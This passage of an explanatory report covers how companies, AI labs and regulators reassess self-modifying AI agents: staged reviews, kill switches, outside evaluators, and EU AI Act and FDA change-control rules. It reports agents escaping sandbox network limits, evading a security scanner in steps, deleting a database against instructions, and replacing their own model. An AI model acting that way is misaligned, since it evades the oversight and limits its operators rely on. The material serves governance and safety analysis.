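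The evidence about harm is better for auto mode. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and a model graded how serious any damage was. Among sessions where users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

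Preventing a single accident can save enough money to pay for weeks of review. In one case inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude from issuing commands that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train models. If 300 GPUs had each lost a day's work at $2.50 an hour, the loss would have been $18,000, enough to pay for about five weeks of reading at the $523 a day in the earlier example. Anthropic does not say how many such accidents auto mode prevents in a typical month, so an operator cannot use this case to set a budget.

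These results concern individual actions, and there is much less evidence about the value of reviewing an agent's changes to itself. Nobody knows how much the harmful rules that the self-healing harness rejected would have hurt real users, or how many of the other rejected rules would have helped. Running the harness without its admission test, for comparison, would probably cost about as much as the original runs, or roughly $300.

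## How companies reassess agents they have released

No company can run every check on every change, so each needs rules for which changes to review, who reviews them and who can stop the agent. A retailer that builds a refund agent on a vendor's model knows its own tools and customers but cannot inspect the model's weights. The laboratory that trained the model can, but it sees little of the harnesses its customers build.

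### Widening an agent's remit

Companies often approve software by listing what it will do, testing each item and signing off the list. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, explains that this suited ordinary software because it carries out steps that somebody coded, gives the same output for the same input, and changes only through releases that engineers can inspect. An agent chooses its own steps. If the refund agent has six tools and makes ten calls, it can choose among about 60 million sequences (6¹⁰), not counting differences in what the customer writes.

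A more general list doesn't solve the problem. An entry such as "resolve delivery complaints" would also have covered the lost-parcel procedure that nobody wanted. With a very detailed list, the agent would need a new approval whenever a customer had an unusual complaint.

The alternative is to approve a small remit and widen it as evidence builds up. The 3/n rule for clean sessions offers one way to set the pace. Let L be the largest refund the agent may pay without asking, and c the average loss per session that the retailer will tolerate. If every serious failure costs the full L, the retailer needs

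n = 3L/c

clean sessions before it raises the limit to L. The table uses a tolerated loss of 10 cents per session.

| New limit | Clean sessions needed first | Time at 10,000 sessions a month |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 600 | 2 days |
| $100 | 3,000 | 9 days |
| $1,000 | 30,000 | 3 months |

A clean record under a $20 limit is weak evidence of how the agent would handle $100. The retailer would therefore have the agent propose larger refunds and let a supervisor decide on them. Quick approvals would be poor evidence too, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Someone should check the proposals against the courier's records before counting them as clean. Even then, few of the 30,000 sessions would involve amounts near $1,000, and fraudsters may ignore the agent until its limit makes fraud worthwhile.

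The retailer also has to be willing to reduce what the agent is allowed to do again. If the agent adopts a new payment procedure, the retailer should lower its limit until new sessions support a higher one.

An agent's situation can also change without any decision by its operator. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, distinguishes three settings. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent, as when the refund agent consults the retailer's own logistics agent. In a federated setting, several organisations agree on common rules, as the retailer and a courier might. In an open setting, agents interact with no central authority over them.

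The retailer can pause its logistics agent and ask the courier to pause another, but if customers start sending their own agents to complain, it can only refuse to deal with those agents. Complaints from agents could increase gradually while the refund agent and its permissions stay the same. A sensible retailer would review the refund agent again if this happened, because the earlier evidence came from conversations with people.

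### Who owns the risk and who can stop the agent

Responsibility for an agent's action is harder to assign than in ordinary software, where the team that owns a component is responsible for its faults. The model, the author of the prompt, the owner of a tool and the manager who approved the agent may all have contributed. Air Canada disputed its responsibility after its chatbot invented a refund policy, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024.

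Iyer recommends naming an owner for three things that usually fall between teams. The examples below apply the idea to the refund agent.

| What needs an owner | How it could fail | What should trigger a review |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour of each tool | The courier starts marking parcels "delivered" when they reach a depot | Tracking results stop matching the tool's specification |
| The chain of actions | A complaint leads to a stored note, and the note to larger payments | The agent pays more than its declared task allows |
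| The boundary with other teams | Accounting treats the agent's guess that a parcel is lost as a fact and bills the courier | Another system acts on an unconfirmed guess |

The failure in the last row resembles Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an automated system treated people's averaged income as their actual income and raised about $1.76 billion in unlawful debts. Iyer acknowledges that Robodebt used simple arithmetic instead of a language model, but the mistake was in how the next system used the estimate.

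The boundary also complicates rollback. If the retailer restores last month's agent, accounting will still have billed the courier for parcels that were never lost. Someone needs the authority to stop the agent and to correct the records of teams that have already acted on its output. The retailer could let any engineer on duty pause payments, but allow only the person who owns the risk to resume them. A mistaken pause delays some payments, but this usually does less harm than waiting for the risk owner to respond before pausing.

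An engineer could not rely on conventional alerts to know when to act. Crashes, slow responses and high error rates trigger these alerts, and an agent that overpays customers may cause none of them. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite an instruction not to change the code. Such a deletion can run without an error, so the alert has to depend on what the agent did.

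*AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), covers failures that develop slowly. It advises customers to score a sample of live sessions, add periodic human reviews, and set alerts for persistent declines as well as for scores that cross a limit. It also recommends labeling every deployment, configuration update and model change, so that customers can trace a fall in quality to its cause.

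Labels help only with changes that somebody knows about. Besides recording those, Iyer wants teams to detect unannounced changes, such as a shift in how an outside tool behaves. The hourly test that Chauvin and colleagues ran on vendors' models is one way to do this, and a daily comparison of the refund agent's stored notes would be another.

Iyer's own evidence comes from a model of how teams work. It scores how well three types of team would detect, contain and escalate a set of imagined failures, and teams that rely more on agents do worse. This result assumes that teams running agents lack named owners for the three areas in the table, and it disappeared when Iyer reversed that assumption. The analysis therefore gives a reason to name owners, but it doesn't measure how many companies haven't.

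### Validating changes before release

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* tells customers that changes to an agent should be "validated before deployed, not modified at runtime". It acknowledges that changing an agent at runtime brings faster feedback. But the feedback is noisy and can make the agent worse, and a bad automatic update can reach every running copy at once.

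The recommended process has four steps:

1. Collect feedback on each tool call, each task and each session.
2. Score the agent regularly against examples of good work.
3. When scores show a systematic decline, write alternative prompts and test them away from live use.
4. Release the best one gradually.

Customers should also monitor the process itself. If the program that collects feedback fails silently, no new scores arrive and nobody sees a decline.

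This advice doesn't require a person to approve every change. AWS expects automated prompt improvement to replace much manual tuning, provided the tests come first. Of the tools described earlier, HarnessOpt meets the first half of the rule because it tests each edit before keeping it. The self-healing harness does not, because its rules take effect before the replay. Hermes Agent is more permissive than either, since it decides for itself what to keep.

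How much freedom an operator can safely allow an agent depends on what a bad change could do before someone removes it. A coding agent working in an isolated copy of a project can try a new skill immediately, because a bad skill would do little damage there. The refund agent would be paying real customers during the trial. The operator also has to apply the rule to memory as well as to prompts and configuration files, since the lost-parcel procedure entered the refund agent through its memory.

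AWS rates the risk of ignoring this advice as medium, and the risk of not evaluating an agent after release as high. The company sells an evaluation service that does much of what it recommends. Neither page gives the number of customers who follow the guidance. The review by Xia and colleagues does not show what companies use either, because it counted only what tools offer.

### When a laboratory reassesses a model

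AI laboratories publish policies on when they will test their models for dangerous abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds that they commonly schedule evaluations during training, before release and after release.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet legal requirements. Under the framework, OpenAI will reassess a model covered by EU rules, and update its risk report as appropriate, if it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined the case for accepting the model's risk. The framework's examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or connections to OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

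OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception could leave the older model without an updated report, even though customers may keep running agents on it long after its successor appears. OpenAI says it "may" run lighter tests between full assessments when it updates a model or suspects the risk has changed, which is a weaker commitment than the six-monthly decision.

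These policies address much larger harms than those a retailer worries about. The framework's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The refund agent would have to make ten million improper payments of $100 to lose $1 billion. A retailer therefore cannot assume that a laboratory's reassessment of its model will detect a small increase in improper refunds.

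The framework treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because a harness can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. But its examples of reasons to reassess do not include a customer's agent rewriting its own harness.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends what safeguards the model needs. The company's leaders can approve or reject the group's recommendations, including advice against a release, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

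### Thresholds for self-improving systems

The *Frontier Governance Framework* also sorts models into three tiers by the risk that people will lose control of them. A model in the lowest tier completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives only when a test strongly prompts it to. A model in the middle tier matches an expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection across several kinds of test. A model in the highest tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for the risks of self-improvement.

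Tiers based on a model's abilities can miss risks that come from how people connect the model to other software. In Irregular's demonstration, the coding agent needed only the right access to be able to replace its own model, and it did so without hiding anything or outperforming an expert.

Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, is about how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements help it make further ones. It also covers which configurations call for stronger safeguards. An operator would find a threshold based on configuration easier to apply than one based on ability. The retailer can check whether its agent can train and deploy a model, but has no good way to measure whether the model could evade detection.

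There is no accepted standard yet for reassessing released agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that self-modifying systems need a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like". The institute is developing guidance with laboratories and researchers.

### Staged reviews at OpenAI

Laboratories also use their newest models, often before the public can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model enters the next stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes how the protections change between stages.

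| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' real work, outside isolation | Training to behave as intended, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Customers' work | Training to behave as intended, automatic filters, investigation of misuse |

This is another way to expand what an agent is allowed to do as evidence builds up. The second stage is a large step because the model gains access to the internet, employees' messages and OpenAI's source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model evades restrictions and replays records of earlier coding sessions to see how the model tends to behave. It then monitors everything the model does in internal use, and reviews the resulting alerts before releasing its most capable models to the public.

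OpenAI has also built a central switch that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The switch works in the system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function. If the switch fails, the output of OpenAI's most advanced research models also stops.

The switch's 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor gives the order, which can come late. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops such work automatically when it detects a connection to the internet.

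After the incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers. According to its account of long-running models, OpenAI had also paused internal use of a model that got around a security scanner through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own. It rebuilt the safeguards to follow whole sequences of actions and turned the incidents into new tests.

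These pauses are better evidence than a written policy because OpenAI lost time on its most valuable models. But they followed failures that OpenAI had already detected, and the accounts are the company's own. The pauses do not show how often a scheduled review has held back a model when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

The written arguments behind these decisions are less developed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says laboratories should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run of this kind. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Keeping a safety case current as an agent changes would be even harder.

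### Outside assessors

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to let outsiders check their work from inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would receive access similar to an employee's. The company says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it for money or operations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have company equipment and office space. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

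| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's for METR, less for other evaluators | On site, within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's powers over the text | Can require redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

OpenAI's protocol also covers disputes, assessors' conflicts of interest, and conversations with employees. The arrangement is a pilot, so its rules are still mostly intentions.

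METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe which findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know which findings they must take on trust, but they cannot check the reasoning behind them.

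Redaction need not be this extensive. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess whether agents used inside the companies could end up running outside their control. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The later study covered how fast a company's research is moving, which is probably more useful to competitors.

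In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to unpublished material and publicly concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. This is good evidence that METR can criticise a company that gives it access. To show that such reviews make agents safer, a laboratory would also have to report what it changed in response.

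## Legal duties when an approved system changes

It is illegal to sell an unapproved medical device, whereas a laboratory that ignores its own safety policy may lose trust without breaking the law. Laws that require approval usually cover the assessed version of a product. If an agent has rewritten part of itself since the assessment, its maker needs to know whether it still counts as the same product.

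These laws largely do not cover the refund agent. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, but does not list paying refunds. If the retailer also bought an agent to rank applicants for shop jobs, that agent would be high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) uses a similar tool to explore how the law treats changes.

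### Substantial modification in the EU

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment before release. This checks the system against the EU AI Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Under Article 43, the provider of a hiring system does this assessment without an outside body, so an "approved" hiring system is one that the provider has checked itself, with the result documented.

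Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current user will keep using it. The provider need not redo all the work, because the EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr cites, lets makers reuse tests and documents for anything the change does not affect. If the retailer, not the vendor, makes the change, the retailer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

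*Recital 128* of the Act sets a lower threshold than the Act's definition. It includes any change that "may affect" compliance, while the definition requires an actual effect. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override its articles. The difference matters for an agent because almost any new note might affect its accuracy.

Schnurr describes several changes that are hard to classify. The retailer's staff might retrain the hiring tool on the latest year's applications, or lower the score an applicant needs for the shortlist. Lowering the score changes no code or training data, but it changes who gets interviews. The vendor might also replace the underlying model with a newer one that is much more or less accurate. In each case, the classification depends largely on what the vendor wrote in its first assessment.

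### Changes planned in advance

Article 43 makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must also explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes.

For example, the vendor could document that the hiring agent may save notes about equivalent job titles. The vendor could also promise to test each note on past applications and remove any that changes the share of women shortlisted by more than two percentage points. A note that changes the share by three points would fall outside the plan.

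Five notes might each move it by one point in the same direction, so that each change is within the limit but the total exceeds it. The definition leaves open whether to judge small changes separately or together. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodically reassessing the total effect, but notes that this would add to companies' costs.

### When the EU rules start to apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before many of them were due to apply.

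| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in application |
| December 2, 2027 | Main rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Main rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Act's articles on reassessment and monitoring are not postponed, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. In December 2026, the hiring agent's vendor therefore has no practical duty under these articles to reassess the agent after a change.

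Systems already on the market before the new dates get a further exemption. The high-risk rules will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after those dates, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption refers to "significant changes in their designs" rather than "substantial modification", and it is unclear whether a growing collection of notes would count. A vendor that wants to keep the exemption may have a reason not to fix known faults.

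Companies also lack much of the promised guidance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. The Commission had not yet published its planned guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

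### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to use it to check that the systems still comply. The Digital Omnibus dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, three months before the hiring rules apply.

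Monitoring matters most where a change has effects outside the part that changed. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set the threshold for alarms after surgery. The vendor of the scoring system recalibrates it under a documented plan, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it on, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification, and each could see good results from its own tests.

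Article 73, as adopted in 2024, also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An ordinary overpayment would not qualify, but unlawful discrimination by a hiring agent might.

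While investigating, a provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The article doesn't mention systems that alter themselves. If the hiring agent shortened its notes every night, it could erase the faulty note before anybody read it, so a sensible provider would freeze the agent and save a copy before investigating.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

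The retailer's vendor probably builds on a model from a large laboratory, which has its own legal duties. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". The code is voluntary. Companies can use it to help show that they comply with the law, but signing it does not create a legal presumption that they do.

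According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a signatory to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sends the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before releasing it. After release, signatories carry out what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls "light-touch evaluations", add further safeguards, monitor the model and report incidents. They must update the report if something, such as further training or access to new tools, seriously undermines their case for accepting the risk. For their most capable models, they must normally update it at least every six months.

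Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The deadline is five days for a serious security breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, finds the criteria for a serious incident unclear.

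The code also requires companies to assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a checklist for assigning them, because this measure most needed clarification. All of these duties fall on the laboratory, which may never know if the retailer's hiring agent rewrites its own notes.

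### Predetermined change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for approving changes in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a maker's plan have three parts. The examples are for an imaginary program that ranks chest scans by urgency.

| Part of the plan | What the maker describes | Example |
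|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Each modification it intends to make | Retrain the model on images from new scanners |
| Method | How it will develop, test and release each one | Test on 1,000 unseen scans, and release only if the program finds at least 95% of urgent cases |
| Impact | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together | Better results on new scanners, possibly worse ones on old scanners |

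The FDA reviews the plan along with the application to sell the device. The maker can then introduce any change the plan describes without a new application, provided it follows the method. If a new version finds only 93% of urgent cases, the maker should not release it. The FDA advises makers to include a limited number of specific, testable changes that keep the device within its intended use.

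Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules. A maker generally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. The maker can record smaller changes in its own files. Rewriting the plan also generally requires a new review, so a maker cannot widen its own permission after approval.

The FDA first issued the final version of this guidance in December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that this version widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general but otherwise changed little from the draft.

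Other US guidance on monitoring is less specific. The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, recommends monitoring plans that cover user feedback, incidents and changes. In its 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve told banks to validate material changes to a model and to review each model at least once a year. An agent that handles 10,000 sessions a month and changes every 500 sessions would go through 240 versions between annual reviews. Neither document defines when a changed system becomes a new one.

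### A new lesson and a new model

The table shows how the two approaches apply to the hiring agent in the EU, once the rules take effect, and to the scan program in the US. In the table, "plan" means the vendor's documented changes in the EU and the FDA's change control plan in the US.

| Change | Hiring agent | Scan program |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves a lesson that fits the plan | Not a substantial modification | No new submission if the lesson passes the agreed tests |
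| The agent saves a lesson outside the plan | Substantial if it affects compliance or purpose | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| The agent installs a new model that fits the plan | Probably not substantial, but unsettled | No new submission if the maker follows the agreed method |
| The agent installs a new model outside the plan | Very likely substantial | Very likely needs a new submission |

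For unplanned lessons, the content matters more than the size of the edit. A one-sentence note that "till operator" and "cashier" mean the same job would hardly affect the hiring agent's compliance. An equally short note to rank people lower for gaps in their employment could disadvantage parents and people who have been ill, and would probably be a substantial modification. Somebody therefore has to read or test each note before the agent uses it, but there is no time for this if the agent applies its lessons immediately.

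The law is also unclear about who made the change. The AI Act transfers the provider's duties to a company that substantially modifies a system. If the vendor built the memory, the retailer's applicants supplied the experience and the agent wrote the note, neither company deliberately modified the system. Their contract could settle who pays for a reassessment, but not whom the authorities hold responsible.

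A lesson that an agent saves can even turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. Suppose the retailer gives its staff a general assistant, and some of them use it to compare applicants' CVs. The assistant saves a procedure for ranking candidates and begins to offer it. Schnurr warns that the Act is poorly suited to an agent whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. In this example, nobody decided to use the assistant for hiring, and there is no earlier assessment to compare it with. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, but the draft could still change.

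Replacing a model is easier to classify. If the hiring agent retrained and replaced its own model, as Irregular's coding agent did, earlier accuracy and bias results would no longer apply to the model in use. The vendor would have to reassess the system, and until it did, the retailer would be ranking real applicants with an unassessed system.

It is less clear whether the vendor could exempt a switch to another company's model by planning it. The exception in Article 43 covers systems that "continue to learn", which fits retraining better than replacing the model. But the definition of substantial modification excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned, so a planned switch might not count as one.

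A separate rule determines whether someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider of one. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they do if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. If a model was first trained on 15 trillion tokens, fine-tuning it on 5 million would use about a three-millionth of the original computing power. Yet Irregular's demonstration showed that such light training can remove a refusal. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, has explored directly measuring changes in a model's abilities and answers, which would be a better guide for an agent that retrains itself.

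### How much a plan can cover

Advance plans let companies repair systems without waiting for a new approval each time. If the scan program misses urgent cases on a new scanner, a delay of several months could harm patients. Without a plan, a company may also avoid small improvements because each might trigger more paperwork, a danger Schnurr raises about a strict reading of the AI Act. A plan can specify what kinds of notes the agent may write, what tests they must pass and who can stop them, without spelling out every future sentence.

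The opposing argument is that nobody can describe open-ended self-modification in advance. A regulator who accepts a plan allowing "any change that passes our tests" approves the tests without knowing what the changes will be. SE-Agent learned only from ordinary software repairs, but afterwards it refused far fewer requests for malicious code. A maker might well have planned for this learning and tested each new version only on repairs, which would not have measured refusals. The FDA's preference for a few specific changes reduces this problem, but it also excludes much of what makes a self-modifying agent useful.

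Frequent changes also weaken a plan's tests. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test scans are urgent, and a version must find at least 95 of them to pass. A version that would find only 90% of urgent cases in the long run has about a 6% chance of passing. That may be tolerable for a maker that releases one update a year. But if an agent proposed 20 such versions, each tested on fresh scans, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 69%. A plan for a self-modifying agent should therefore limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence as attempts accumulate.

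The first argument is convincing for an agent that can edit only a narrow part of itself, such as a list of job titles, because its maker can test the likely effects and block all other edits. It is much weaker for an agent that can train and install its own model. The vendor can promise in its documentation that the agent will not do this, but that promise is reliable only if the agent lacks the access to do so.
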